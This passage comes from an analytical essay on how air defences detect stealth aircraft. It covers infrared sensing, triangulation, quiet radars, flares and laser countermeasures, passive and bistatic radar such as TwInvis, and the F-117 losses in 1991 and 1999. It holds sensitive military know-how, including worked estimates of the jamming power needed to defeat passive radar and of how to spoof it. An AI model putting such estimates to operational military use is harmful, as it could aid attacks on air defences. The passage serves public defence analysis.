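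Several receivers can use a jammer's signal to find its position as well as its direction. Noise never repeats, so the recordings from two sites match at only one time shift, which is the difference in arrival time. The receivers can also locate an aircraft that uses range-gate pull-off, because the false delay its jammer adds is the same for every receiver and cancels out of the differences in arrival time.

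An opponent can still flood the receivers with noise if it knows roughly where they are. This may hide weaker transmissions from other aircraft, but it also reveals the jamming aircraft's position. A drone that imitates a fighter's radar is a better deception, because the system will locate the drone correctly but the defender will mistake it for a fighter.

### Heat

Infrared search-and-track sensors scan the sky for warm objects. Infrared seekers do the same over a smaller area from the nose of a missile. The hottest parts of an aircraft are the inside of the engine nozzle and the exhaust, but its skin gets warm as well. At high altitude, where the air is about −56 °C, air coming to rest against the nose of an aircraft heats up to −21 °C at Mach 0.9 and 85 °C at Mach 1.8. A surface at 85 °C radiates about four times as much energy as one at −21 °C.

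Infrared energy makes the trip only once, so a sensor receives

$$E = \frac{I\,e^{-\alpha R}}{R^2},$$

where $I$ is the strength of the source in the sensor's direction and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the atmosphere absorbs and scatters the energy. In perfectly clear air, reducing an aircraft's heat tenfold would cut detection range by 68 percent, against 44 percent for the same reduction in radar cross-section. But a tenfold reduction in heat is much harder to achieve, since the engines have to burn fuel.

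Air can greatly reduce a sensor's range. A sensor that could detect a target at 100 kilometres with no atmosphere in the way would have a range of about 70 kilometres if the air removed 1 percent of the energy per kilometre, as it might at high altitude, and about 27 kilometres if it removed 10 percent. Thick cloud can block the signal altogether. *机载定向红外对抗系统* (吴 and 张, 2026), an article in China's military newspaper, names cloud, rain and fog among the weaknesses of portable heat-seeking missiles, but still calls these missiles a main threat to low-flying aircraft.

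The long ranges in press reports therefore mean little without the conditions they apply to. The Star's *China’s heat-seeking radar with 300km range boosts anti-stealth tech, say defence scientists* (2022) describes a Chinese sensor that tracked civil aircraft at 285 kilometres. Airliners fly high, in thin, dry air, and are not designed to hide their heat. EurAsian Times' *B-21, F-22, F-35* repeats a 2015 report that the sensor on China's J-20 fighter can detect a B-2 at 150 kilometres and an F-22 at 110. Those figures would be much more useful with the angle of view, since an aircraft is much hotter from behind than from the front.

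The more modest claim that stealth aircraft hide from radar better than they hide their heat has stronger support. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *Detection Performance Improving Method Analysis of Infrared Imaging Seeker against Stealth Aircraft* that stealth makes detection harder for both radar-guided and infrared-guided missiles, but that infrared guidance has the advantage.

Infrared sensors also have to deal with clutter, the unwanted signals from sunlit cloud edges, the ground and the sun. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) gives the resolution of one Chinese infrared sensor as 0.375 milliradians, or about three metres at a distance of eight kilometres. At that resolution, the sky from horizon to horizon contains some 45 million pixels. If one pixel in a million gave a false alarm, every scan would produce about 45 false targets,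 so the sensor has to follow each candidate over several scans before reporting it.

### Getting a range from directions

A single infrared sensor measures a target's direction but not its range. A bright aircraft far away can look the same as a faint one nearby, so the pilot can't tell from brightness whether the target is within missile range. The pilot can estimate the range by turning and watching how the direction changes, as submarine crews do with sonar, but this takes time and works only if the target keeps to a predictable course. A laser rangefinder is quicker but requires transmitting.

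Missile seekers can guide a missile without measuring the range to the target. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target are on a collision course, so the missile steers to keep the direction constant. Direction alone is enough to hit an aircraft, but not to decide from far away when to launch.

Two sensors can find the range by triangulation. Each gives a line, and the target is where the lines cross. For a target at the same distance $R$ from both sensors, an angular error $\delta\theta$ in one of them shifts the crossing point in range by

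$$\delta R = \frac{R^2}{b}\,\delta\theta,$$

where $b$ is the distance between the sensors. With sensors 30 kilometres apart, a target 60 kilometres away and an error of one milliradian, the range is wrong by 120 metres. If both sensors have independent errors of that size, the typical error is 170 metres. From side to side it is only about 45 metres. The range error grows quickly with distance:

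| Distance to target | Range error, sensors 30 km apart | Range error, sensors 10 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 40 m | 130 m |
| 60 km | 170 m | 510 m |
| 120 km | 680 m | 2,040 m |

Two fighters flying ten kilometres apart would therefore get a poor estimate of the range to a distant target. They could fly farther apart, but they would still have to exchange data, usually by radio, and those transmissions can also give them away.

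Several targets at once are also harder to locate. If two sensors observe ten aircraft at the same height, each sensor produces ten bearing lines, and these can cross at up to a hundred points, only ten of which mark aircraft. In practice, differences in height rule out many of the false crossings, and a third sensor removes most of the rest, though clutter adds new lines.

### Silence and quieter radars

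The simplest way to counter a system that locates transmitters is to stop transmitting, which air forces and navies call emission control. This requires no new equipment, but a pilot with the radar off has to find targets some other way. The system's receivers therefore have an effect even when they detect nothing, because the opponent has stopped using its radar to avoid being located.

Networks reduce this disadvantage, since one aircraft can use its radar while another, closer to the enemy, stays silent. 焦 (2026), in *美军新远程空空导弹有哪些不凡之处？*, expects the new American air-to-air missile, the AIM-260, to take target data from other platforms, so that a stealth fighter could fire it without turning on its own radar. Much about the missile is still secret, and this is partly an inference from its purpose. Another platform would still have to find the target, and if it used radar, the enemy could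 locate it.

A radar can also transmit in ways that are harder to detect. Such low-probability-of-intercept radars exploit the fact that their signal must travel to the target and back, while a receiver listening for it picks it up after a one-way trip. Cutting the power to a sixteenth halves the radar's range but quarters the distance at which the receiver can pick up the signal.

A radar can avoid even that loss of range by spreading its energy over time. One kilowatt for a microsecond contains the same energy as one watt for a millisecond. The radar's matched filter is designed for its waveform, so it can add up the energy from the whole millisecond and detect the target about as well as before. An opponent's receiver that reacts to peak power gets a signal a thousand times weaker. If it could pick up the radar at 300 kilometres before, it now has to come within about ten. Spreading the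 signal over a wide band of frequencies and keeping the side lobes low make the radar even harder to detect.

Receivers can respond by collecting for longer and comparing recordings from several sites, which brings out a weak signal even when its waveform is unknown. This part of the contest is an ordinary countermeasure cycle, with each side adjusting its processing. Stealth favors the receivers, because a radar needs far more energy to find a stealth aircraft and so has very little room to make its signal harder to detect.

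### Cooler exhausts, flares and lasers

To reduce an aircraft's infrared signature, designers mix the hot exhaust with cooler air, use wide, flat nozzles that speed up the mixing, and place the engines so that the airframe hides the hottest parts. These measures can reduce thrust and add weight. EurAsian Times mentions a mirror-like metallic coating on several American stealth aircraft that is supposed to lower the infrared signature, though it cannot reduce the heat from the exhaust.

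Flares are the older countermeasure against heat-seeking missiles. Early seekers steered towards the brightest source, and a burning flare was brighter than an engine. Missile designers then made seekers that compared two wavelengths, because a flare is hotter than an engine and emits a different balance of wavelengths. Flare makers developed mixtures that came closer to the engine's balance. Later seekers form an image and can reject a point of light that appears suddenly and falls behind the aircraft.

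Directed infrared countermeasures use a laser instead. In the American AN/AAQ-24, as 吴 and 张 describe it, an ultraviolet sensor detects the approaching missile, an infrared tracker aims a turret at it, and a modulated laser misleads the seeker. The system needs the ultraviolet sensor because the seeker gives no warning of its own. One turret usually deals with one missile at a time. The equipment is also expensive and heavy, so it suits transports, tankers and helicopters. The Russian Su-57 is almost the only current fighter that has it built in. 吴 and 张 also report that portable heat-seeking missiles damaged or shot down several advanced combat aircraft, including an F-35A, between 2024 and 2026.

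### Recognising stealth fighters by their heat

In August 2026, the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese attempt to get past flares with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. *Китайский ИИ научили узнавать F-22 и F-35 по тепловому следу* (Antipov, 2026) describes the work in some detail. The researchers came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, China's air-to-air missile academy and a state laboratory for target detection, and published in the *Journal of Electronic Measurement and Instrumentation*.

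The team collected 3,245 infrared images of several kinds of aerial target, including simulated F-22s and F-35s, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. The network uses the pattern of the heat rather than its brightness. That pattern is steadier for an aircraft than for a flare, which lights up and dies away. The network correctly identified 97.1 percent of the test images overall but about 90 percent of the simulated stealth fighters, for which the error rate was roughly three times as high.

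Much of the work went into making the network small enough for a missile. The researchers merged some of its operations and stored each of its numbers in eight bits. It ended up with 16 percent of the parameters and 19 percent of the computation of heavier designs. On a chip costing a few hundred yuan (less than a hundred dollars), it still reached 96.4 percent and used 2.2 watts. It took about 1.5 milliseconds per image, in which time a missile closing at 1,000 metres per second would travel a metre and a half.

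The engineering result looks solid, but it does not show that a missile can find an F-35. Sputnik Brasil's *China cria IA para míssil que 'enxerga' caças F-22 e F-35* (2026) notes that the heat signatures of the real aircraft are secret. The 90 percent therefore measures how well the network recognises what the researchers assume a stealth fighter looks like. Antipov adds that the main intended use was in a proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead when the missile is close to its target. By then, some other sensor has already found the aircraft and guided the missile to it.

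Recognising a heat pattern also requires a detailed enough image. At a resolution of 0.375 milliradians, an aircraft 19 metres long covers about six pixels at eight kilometres and less than one at 60, so no pattern is visible at long range. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* acknowledges that nobody has verified the system against real aircraft, yet concludes that American planners have little reason to wait for proof in combat. The experiment is weak evidence for buying better heat management, though doing so may well be worthwhile. Accuracy on a fixed set of images is also a poor guide to performance against an opponent who obtains the model and designs a flare to match the pattern it relies on.

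### How far passive sensing is an exit

Passive sensing easily meets the first condition for an exit. Radar jammers and anti-radar missiles are mostly ineffective against it, and chaff does not affect infrared sensors.

The two methods differ on the second condition, that a reply needs a different kind of equipment. An opponent can reply to the locating of its transmitters by turning them off, which takes no new equipment and was already the standard answer to direction-finding in the first of Clark and Gunzinger's phases. But fighting well in radio silence takes something new, such as infrared sensors or data from other aircraft. Locating transmitters is therefore a way out of the jamming contest against an opponent that depends on its own radar, but it achieves much less against one that has learned to do without it.

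Infrared sensing met the condition when it was new, because the defenses against it (flares, cooled exhausts and laser turrets) have little in common with radar jammers. But air forces have had decades to acquire those defenses. A country that adds a heat-seeking missile today leaves the radar contest and enters another countermeasure cycle. Designers have been improving seekers and flares in response to each other since the Cold War, and the Chinese network is part of that cycle.

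After the change, success depends much less on transmitter power and more on who has to transmit, how well sensors in different places share what they find, and the weather. Neither method can replace radar, because both may fail to detect an aircraft that is behind cloud and not transmitting. The aircraft still reflects radio waves, however, including those from ordinary broadcasting stations, and a receiver can look for these reflections without transmitting.

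## Separating transmitters from receivers

Britain's first successful aircraft-detection experiment used a BBC broadcast instead of a radar transmitter. On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver near the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry and picked up the broadcast's reflection from a Heyford bomber up to eight miles away (Griffiths, 2017, *Passive Radar*). The team could detect the aircraft but had no good way to locate it. Scientists got around this problem in 1936 by having the transmitter and receiver share an antenna, as most radars have done since (Westra, 2009, *Radar versus Stealth*).

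Germany returned to placing transmitters and receivers at separate sites during the war. Its Klein Heidelberg receivers, at six places between Oostvoorne in the Netherlands and Cherbourg, used reflections of the pulses from Chain Home, Britain's coastal radar. Britain could not stop the pulses without switching off its air defences.

A bistatic radar has one transmitter and one receiver, placed far apart. A multistatic radar has several transmitters, several receivers, or both. Either kind is called passive radar when it uses other people's transmissions, as Klein Heidelberg did.

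### Two distances instead of one

In a bistatic radar, the wave travels a distance $R_T$ from the transmitter to the target and a different distance $R_R$ from the target to the receiver. The radar equation becomes

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G_t\,G_r\,\sigma_b\,\lambda^2}{64\,\pi^3 R_T^2 R_R^2}.$$

The bistatic cross-section, $\sigma_b$, measures the energy the target scatters towards the receiver, which may be very different from what it scatters back to the transmitter. If the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, the two distances are equal and the equation reduces to the ordinary one, with its $R^4$ term.

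The strength of the echo depends on the product of the target's distances from the transmitter and the receiver. For the same cross-section, a target 10 kilometres from the receiver and 160 from the transmitter returns as strong an echo as one 40 kilometres from both. Suppose a radar can detect a target up to 60 kilometres away when its transmitter and receiver are together. If they are 150 kilometres apart, it can detect the same target near either site but not halfway between them.

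Separation therefore adds no energy, and it helps against stealth through $\sigma_b$. A tilted panel protects an aircraft by reflecting the radar wave away from the radar, but the reflection may reach a second receiver. If an aircraft is flying level at 10,000 metres, 50 kilometres from a radar, the flat parts of its underside reflect the wave towards the ground about 50 kilometres beyond the aircraft. The radar gets almost nothing back, but a receiver at that spot could get a strong signal.

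At microwave frequencies, detecting the reflection would take some luck. A 3-centimetre wave reflected from a one-metre panel forms a beam only about 1.5 kilometres across after 50 kilometres, and the beam sweeps past any one receiver within seconds. A defender would need a great many receivers, or a way to build a track from occasional detections. Westra's claim that shaping is "less effective" against separated sites seems about right at these wavelengths.

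Longer waves help more, because tilted panels scatter them widely and parts of the aircraft resonate. Griffiths reproduces German measurements on a metal-coated one-tenth scale model of the F-117. Shaping reduced the echo within 70 degrees of the nose at frequencies above 400 megahertz. Around 100 megahertz, where FM radio stations broadcast, the cross-section from the front rose to 4 to 10 square metres. The model had no absorbent coating, but such coatings have little effect at these wavelengths.

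### Forward scatter

One part of the echo does not depend on the aircraft's coating. An aircraft between a transmitter and a receiver casts a radio shadow because it scatters a wave forwards that partly cancels the incoming one. Anything that blocks the beam produces this forward wave, even if it absorbs all the energy that hits it. Under Babinet's principle, a result in optics, a perfect absorber scatters exactly as a hole of the same outline in an infinite metal sheet would.

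For a silhouette of area $A$, the cross-section directly behind the aircraft is

$$\sigma_b = \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2},$$

the same as for a flat metal plate facing the radar. A silhouette of 10 square metres at a wavelength of 3 metres gives about 140 square metres, however stealthy the aircraft.

The enhancement occurs only near the baseline, the line between transmitter and receiver. The forward beam is roughly $\lambda/d$ radians wide for a silhouette of width $d$, which is about 11 degrees when $d$ is 15 metres. The resulting strip is about 5 kilometres wide in the middle of a 100-kilometre baseline, and an aircraft at 900 km/h crosses it in 20 seconds. A 3-centimetre wave would raise the cross-section to 1.4 million square metres but shrink the strip to about 50 metres.

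A bistatic radar also measures range and speed least accurately near the baseline. It finds range from how much later the echo arrives than the direct signal. For a target on the baseline, the two paths are the same length wherever the target is along the line. The echo from an aircraft 5 kilometres above the midpoint of the 100-kilometre baseline travels only 500 metres farther than the direct signal.

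Speed comes from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency caused by the target's motion:

$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda}\cos\delta\,\cos\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the target's speed, $\beta$ is the angle at the target between the directions to the transmitter and the receiver, and $\delta$ is the angle between the target's course and the line that bisects $\beta$. When the target is on the baseline, $\beta$ is 180 degrees, so the shift is zero at any speed. Griffiths shows this with a recording of BBC Radio 4, broadcast from Wrotham in Kent, in which the Doppler shift of an airliner approaching Heathrow passes through zero as the aircraft crosses the baseline.

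*Passive Coherent Location Radar* (Mathis, 2020), an overview from a US Navy weapons laboratory, says a target in this position can be "seen but not located". A row of transmitters and receivers could still warn that something has crossed a border, but tracking the intruder requires echoes from well off the baseline, where the large forward-scatter cross-section is lost.

### From a broadcast to a track

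A radio broadcast is continuous, so it has no pulse that a radar can time to measure distance, and the radar's operator does not know in advance what the signal will contain. A passive radar therefore points one antenna beam at the transmitter to record a clean copy of the signal, called the reference channel. The receiver needs a separate reference channel for each station it uses. With digital broadcasts, it can decode the signal and encode it again, which removes most of the noise from the copy.

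Another beam covers the sky and supplies the surveillance channel, which contains the echoes but also picks up the direct broadcast. For example, a receiver might be 70 kilometres from a 100-kilowatt FM station, with a target of 10 square metres 50 kilometres from both. If the antenna is equally sensitive in both directions, the direct signal is about 1.6 billion times as strong as the echo.

Removing the direct signal takes several methods together, according to Mathis. The operator can put a hill or building between the antenna and the station. An array, often eight simple antennas in a ring, can combine its signals so that those from the station's direction cancel. A canceller then subtracts scaled and delayed copies of the reference signal, much as noise-cancelling headphones do with sound. Filtering out everything without a Doppler shift removes more of the direct signal, along with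 reflections from the ground, but it also removes any target whose shift is close to zero.

The processor next looks for weaker copies of the broadcast in what is left. For every plausible delay $\tau$ and Doppler shift $f$, it calculates

$$\chi(\tau,f)=\int_0^T s(t)\,r^*(t-\tau)\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\,dt,$$

where $s$ is the surveillance signal, $r^*$ is the complex conjugate of the reference signal, and $T$ is the recording time. If the delay and shift match those of an echo, the contributions add up over the whole recording. Otherwise they mostly cancel. One second of an FM signal 50 kilohertz wide strengthens the echo relative to noise by a factor of about 50,000. It also separates targets whose speeds differ by only about 1.5 metres per second.

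A receiver could detect weaker echoes by recording for longer, but only if the target holds its speed. Griffiths gives the maximum useful recording time as roughly $\sqrt{\lambda/a}$ for a target accelerating at $a$ towards or away from the radar. At FM wavelengths, an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about one g, limits it to around half a second. A turning fighter is therefore harder to detect than an airliner on a steady course.

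Each peak in $\chi$ gives one total path length:

$$R_T + R_R = L + c\tau,$$

where $L$ is the length of the baseline. All points with the same total lie on an ellipse with the transmitter and receiver at its foci, or on an ellipsoid in three dimensions. A second transmitter gives another ellipse, and the target is where they cross. Three transmitter-receiver pairs are enough for a position with height. They can be three stations and one receiver, or one station and three receivers. A receiver that also measures the echo's direction can manage with fewer pairs, usually at some cost in accuracy.

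When several aircraft are present, they produce false crossings, as they do with bearing lines. These false crossings are harder to sort out in single-frequency networks, where many transmitters send the same programme on the same channel, because an echo could have come from any transmitter.

The accuracy of all this depends heavily on the bandwidth $B$ of the broadcast. Two targets have to be about

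$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B\cos(\beta/2)}$$

apart to appear as separate echoes. In the table, the bandwidths are typical values and the detection ranges are Westra's, which in 2009 were partly forecasts.

| Broadcast | Bandwidth | Resolution at best | Resolution when β is 150° | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM radio | 50–100 kHz | 1.5–3 km | 6–12 km | 120 km |
| Digital radio | 1.5 MHz | 100 m | 390 m | 36 km |
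| Digital television | 8 MHz | 19 m | 72 m | 120 km |

A radar can locate a single strong echo more precisely than these distances, but two aircraft a kilometre apart will usually merge into one on FM. FM resolution also gets worse when the sound is quiet. Mathis rates speech as the worst material, because of the pauses, and rock music as among the best. Digital signals keep their full bandwidth whatever is being broadcast.

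Broadcasters also aim their power at people on the ground, so an aircraft near the transmitter may be well above the main beam if it flies at the high altitudes where stealth is most useful. Each tenfold drop in the power reaching the target cuts the receiver's detection range by about a factor of three.

### The F-35s over Berlin

Passive radars have been on sale for years. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, marketed one called Silent Sentry, and the French company Thales developed its Homeland Alerter in 2005. The best-known claim that a passive radar detected a stealth aircraft concerns TwInvis, a van-sized system from the German company Hensoldt.

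Hensoldt first presented TwInvis in live operation at the Berlin air show in April 2018 (Hensoldt, 2018). Two F-35s had flown in from Arizona but stayed on the ground throughout the show. C4ISRNET's *Stealthy no more?* (2019) reports, largely from Hensoldt's account, that the company's engineers then moved the radar to a nearby horse farm, learned from the control tower when the jets would leave, and tracked them for 150 kilometres. The engineers had already calibrated the system with the help of strong FM stations in Poland, about 70 kilometres away.

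The F-35s were flying openly, with their transponders broadcasting their positions, and the engineers used those broadcasts to match the passive radar's measurements to the aircraft. Pentagon photographs from the trip to Berlin also show Luneburg lenses, small reflectors that make a stealth aircraft visible to air traffic control. A source close to the F-35 programme told C4ISRNET that the lenses guaranteed that radar could track the jets. Hensoldt replied that the lenses made no difference at the frequencies its radar used.

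The physics supports Hensoldt's account of the lenses. A reflector 20 centimetres across can have a cross-section of about 14 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, but only around a thousandth of a square metre at 3 metres. Even at television wavelengths of about half a metre, it would add only about a twentieth of a square metre, so the echoes probably came from the aircraft themselves.

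The transponders are a more serious problem for the claim because their signals showed the engineers which echoes to look for, though they did not create those echoes. The aircraft also took off close to the radar, where their echoes were strongest, and a tracker can follow a known target outwards on echoes too weak to start a new track. TWZ's *No, Passive Radar Isn’t Going To Make Stealth Technology Obsolete Anytime Soon* adds that the jets were not configured for combat and that the operators knew the local radio environment well. The episode is decent evidence that an F-35 reflects a usable amount of broadcast energy, but it gives very little indication of how far away TwInvis would first detect one arriving unannounced with its transponder off.

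Both companies also had products to sell, and Lockheed was competing to replace Germany's Tornado aircraft at the time. The story may have had more influence than the evidence justified. C4ISRNET reports that after rumours of the tracking spread, companies working on a Franco-German-Spanish fighter increasingly saw stealth as less attractive.

Later trials tested TwInvis as a working part of an air defence. In autumn 2018, the German defence ministry sponsored a week of air traffic measurements across southern Germany. Army Recognition's *German Air Force testing Hensoldt's Twinvis passive radar* describes further air force tests. According to Janes, Hensoldt had contracts for several systems inside and outside NATO by 2023. The company says one TwInvis can use up to 16 FM transmitters and five digital networks to track 200 aircraft within 250 kilometres.

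The most advanced public trial took place at the German exercise Timber Express in 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Hensoldt passive radar integrated for air defence during Exercise Timber Express 2026*, reports that TwInvis supplied its air picture to the arms maker Rheinmetall's Skymaster command system, which was controlling a battery of anti-aircraft guns. This is progress on connecting the radar to weapons, but Rheinmetall's announcement describes a shared air picture, not guns aimed by passive radar alone. None of these later reports mentions a stealth aircraft in combat configuration among the targets.

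### BAE Systems' portable receiver

On 17 November 2026, the British company BAE Systems presented a much smaller passive radar. Brombach (2026, *Ny radar kan oppdage droner i det skjulte*) reports that the radar fits in the boot of an SUV and is meant for police and power station operators as well as armed forces. It uses signals from sources such as digital television and mobile networks, and BAE says it gives the range, height, speed and direction of anything from a small drone to a large aircraft.

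Those signals are well suited to detecting drones. A quadcopter 30 centimetres across is a tenth of an FM wavelength and scatters very little of an FM signal, but it is comparable in size to the wavelengths used by digital television and mobile networks. Mobile masts transmit much less power than television towers, however, so the radar will probably have a shorter range when it relies on them.

The price may matter more than the size. BAE says the system could cost up to ten times less than many existing passive radars (Adrien, 2026, *Ce radar mobile peut repérer les avions sans émettre d'ondes*). In its brochure, the company attributes the low cost to off-the-shelf parts. A defender with cheap receivers could cover more viewing angles and tolerate losing a few receivers. The cost figures are still the manufacturer's, and field trials with military, police and infrastructure partners are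 due to run through 2027. BAE has made no specific claim about stealth aircraft.

The company also plans to connect the radar to equipment that jams a drone's guidance. Although the radar's receiver would emit no signal, an opponent could locate the jammer as easily as any other transmitter.

### Broadcasters, weapons and data links

Passive radar depends on transmitters its operators do not control. TWZ notes that an attacker can bomb them, that broadcasters often go off the air in wartime, and that remote areas may have too few signals to use. These objections are stronger in a desert or at sea than in Europe, where a receiver has many stations to choose from and some, like the Polish ones near Berlin, may be in another country. A defender can also build its own simple transmitters, well away from the receivers and crews. An attacker could still destroy these, but would have to keep finding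 them.

Passive radar's weakness in guiding weapons is harder to overcome. C4ISRNET and TWZ both describe it as a means of cueing, not yet accurate enough to guide a missile all the way to its target. As with VHF radar, the defender still needs a fire-control radar to guide the missile, and that radar reveals its position when it transmits. Digital television signals reduce the shortfall in accuracy, but guiding a missile also requires a continuous track.

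Westra argued in 2009 that passive radar could become good enough to help target stealth aircraft, perhaps making air superiority too costly for the United States. One way to target the aircraft without a fire-control radar would be to send a heat-seeking missile close enough for its own sensor to find them. The missile would need course corrections by radio on the way, and TWZ says the few missiles that could do this are mostly still concepts.

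Data links also undermine the claim that passive radar is silent. A receiver has to report what it finds, and TwInvis did so at Timber Express through Link 16, NATO's tactical radio network. Janes' *Elta Systems reveals new passive radar system* describes an Israeli design whose receiving sites all depend on a link to a central processor. An attacker who jams such a link, or destroys the processor, can disable the system without finding any of the receivers. Using buried cables instead would fix the receivers in place.

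Separated sites used to be hard to synchronise, and Griffiths credits GPS with solving the problem. Jamming GPS is a weaker countermeasure than this suggests, because a receiver with its own reference channel times both the echo and the direct broadcast by the same clock. Receivers that combine finished tracks need their clocks to agree only to within about a hundredth of a second, in which an airliner moves 2.5 metres. Precise shared timing matters mainly where receivers combine raw signals or cannot pick up the transmitter directly.

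### Jamming a receiver whose position is unknown

Griffiths argues that passive radar is difficult to jam because the attacker has to spread the noise over a range of directions. The power involved is surprisingly small, though. For a jammer on the target, the ratio of jamming to echo is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_jG_j}{P_tG_t}\cdot\frac{4\pi R_T^2}{\sigma_b}.$$

The distance to the receiver cancels, so the attacker does not need to know it. With the same 100-kilowatt FM station and the 10-square-metre target 50 kilometres away, one watt of noise, radiated equally in all directions within the station's 50-kilohertz channel, is 31,000 times as strong as the echo. The correlation raises the echo relative to the noise by a factor of 50,000, which leaves it only 1.6 times as strong as the noise, too little for reliable detection. Covering the whole FM band at the same power per kilohertz would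 take about 400 watts. Digital television is harder to jam because its bandwidth is 160 times greater, which raises the power needed per channel by the same factor.

Hidden receivers therefore keep their protection from jamming even when echoes are weak. Receivers at several sites can locate a noise jammer, so a stealth aircraft that jammed would give up much of its advantage to hide from a receiver that might not be there. A separate jamming aircraft avoids this problem, but its noise arrives from a different direction than the echo, so the receiver's antenna array can cancel it.

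Hiding the receivers does more against false targets, which a jammer can create by sending back delayed copies of the broadcast. To place a false aircraft at a chosen point, the jammer has to make the ellipses from all the stations cross there. It can use a different delay for each station, but it needs the receiver's position to calculate them. If there are several receivers, delays that work for one will generally be wrong for the others, and the false target will appear in a different place for each.

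By 2020, according to Mathis, US Navy engineers were developing a generic passive radar for an existing electronic-warfare simulator so that they could test countermeasures against it in a crowded radio environment.

### How much the attacker has to replace

Separating transmitters from receivers passes the first test for a way out of the jamming contest against much of the attacker's existing equipment. Missiles that home in on radar transmissions can find only the transmitter, which may be a television tower far from the defences. Jammers built for microwave radars do not cover the FM band, and stealth shaping becomes somewhat less effective, especially against long waves.

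The second test, whether a reply needs a different kind of equipment, gives a less favourable result. An attacker with cruise missiles can already destroy broadcasting towers. Jamming the FM band would require larger antennas but not a different kind of equipment, and it would work if the attacker accepted the risk of revealing the aircraft. Only deceiving a network of hidden receivers needs something new, starting with a way to find equipment that emits nothing.

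A dense multistatic network lets a defender provide warning and cueing without a contest over transmitter power. Its success depends instead on where the sites are, how many survive and whether they can still communicate. But if the defender then switches on an ordinary fire-control radar to shoot the aircraft down, the contest over power resumes, although the defender has a better idea of where to look.

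## What stealth achieved in combat, what it cost and how opponents replied

Stealth aircraft have flown against serious air defences since 1991, and very few have been shot down or damaged. It is hard to tell how much of that record stealth explains, because the aircraft usually flew at night and at medium altitude, often with jamming support, while other forces attacked the same defences.

### Iraq, 1991

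About 40 F-117s flew some 1,300 sorties in six weeks of the Gulf War, all at night, and Iraqi fire hit none of the aircraft. By the US Air Force's count, they flew about 2 percent of the attack sorties but struck about 40 percent of the strategic targets, such as command bunkers and air-defence centres.

An early failure by non-stealthy aircraft strengthened the case for stealth. On 19 January, a large force of F-16s attacked Baghdad in daylight. Iraqi missiles shot down two, and planners then left the centre of the city to F-117s and cruise missiles.

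In its 1997 report *Operation Desert Storm*, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checked the claims made for the F-117. The Pentagon and Lockheed had reported that 80 percent of its bombs hit their targets. GAO put the rate between 41 and 60 percent, which it still considered highly effective. Part of the difference came from planned strikes in which the pilot dropped no bombs, often because cloud blocked the aircraft's laser.

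The lower hit rate is not evidence against stealth, because cloud has nothing to do with radar. GAO's doubts about whether stealth explains the F-117's survival matter more. The aircraft flew only at night and above the reach of most guns, and jamming aircraft supported some of its missions. The F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, also attacked at night with laser-guided bombs, and it too had no combat losses in about 2,400 sorties.

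A little arithmetic shows how far a record of no losses can go. If an aircraft has a probability $p$ of being lost on each sortie, the chance of flying $n$ sorties without a loss is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The coalition lost 38 aircraft to Iraqi action, roughly one for every 1,800 combat sorties. At that rate, the F-117's 1,300 sorties had a 49 percent chance of passing without a loss. At the 2 percent loss rate of the 1972 bombing of North Vietnam, about 26 aircraft would have been lost over the same number of sorties. Bombing had clearly become much safer since Vietnam, including for the non-stealthy F-111F. The F-117 attacked better-defended targets than most aircraft, which makes its record more impressive than the 49 percent suggests, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how an ordinary bomber would have fared on the same missions.

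### The F-117 shot down in 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. On the fourth night, 27 March, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 west of Belgrade using the S-125 Neva, a radar-guided missile system that the Soviet Union had introduced in 1961. The pilot, Dale Zelko, ejected, and a helicopter rescued him some hours later.

Most public information about the engagement comes from Serbian accounts, especially that of the battery's commander, Zoltán Dani. By these accounts, the crew searched with a P-18, an old VHF radar with a wavelength of about two metres, and found the aircraft at roughly 25 kilometres. Because the P-18 had shown them where to look, they needed the fire-control radar only briefly. Dani limited its transmissions to about 20 seconds each, to give American anti-radar missiles little chance to home in on it. The crew failed to get a lock at first, then got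 one and fired two missiles at about 13 kilometres. One exploded close enough to bring the aircraft down.

Dani has also described modifying the P-18 to work at a longer wavelength, though other members of the unit have disputed parts of his story. The modification isn't needed to explain the detection, since an unmodified P-18 already works at wavelengths where the F-117's shaping helps little. Reports that observers outside Aviano air base in Italy passed on take-off times are also hard to check.

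The distances are consistent with an aircraft that was hard, but not impossible, to detect. The missile could reach about 25 kilometres. If the battery could fire only within 13 kilometres, stealth had reduced the area it defended to about a quarter. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h crosses a circle with a 13-kilometre radius in at most 104 seconds. In that time the crew had to find the aircraft, get a lock and guide a missile to it, which was much easier if they knew roughly where the aircraft would come from.

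Benjamin Lambeth's RAND study *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) lists several American failures that contributed to the loss of the F-117. F-117s had been using similar routes on successive nights. American intelligence aircraft had lost track of the missile batteries, which kept moving. The supporting EA-6B jamming aircraft were 80 to 100 miles away and badly lined up with the Serbian radars, and F-16s with anti-radar missiles had already left. Tripling a jammer's distance cuts the noise that reaches the radar to a ninth, and poor alignment weakens it further.

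The loss of the F-117 counts against the claim that stealth was a way out of the jamming contest, because the Serbian battery needed no new kind of equipment. It combined a VHF radar, a 1960s missile and strict control over its own transmissions. But it also needed an aircraft to come very close without effective jamming, and shootdowns were rare. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties in the 78-day campaign and lost two crewed aircraft, the F-117 and an F-16.

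Dani's unit also takes credit for shooting down the F-16, so one unusually skilful crew may account for all of NATO's combat losses of crewed aircraft, whatever their radar cross-section. The two losses may therefore be poor evidence that stealth made aircraft more vulnerable, even though the F-117 flew far fewer sorties than the F-16 and so had a higher loss rate.

### Iran in June 2025

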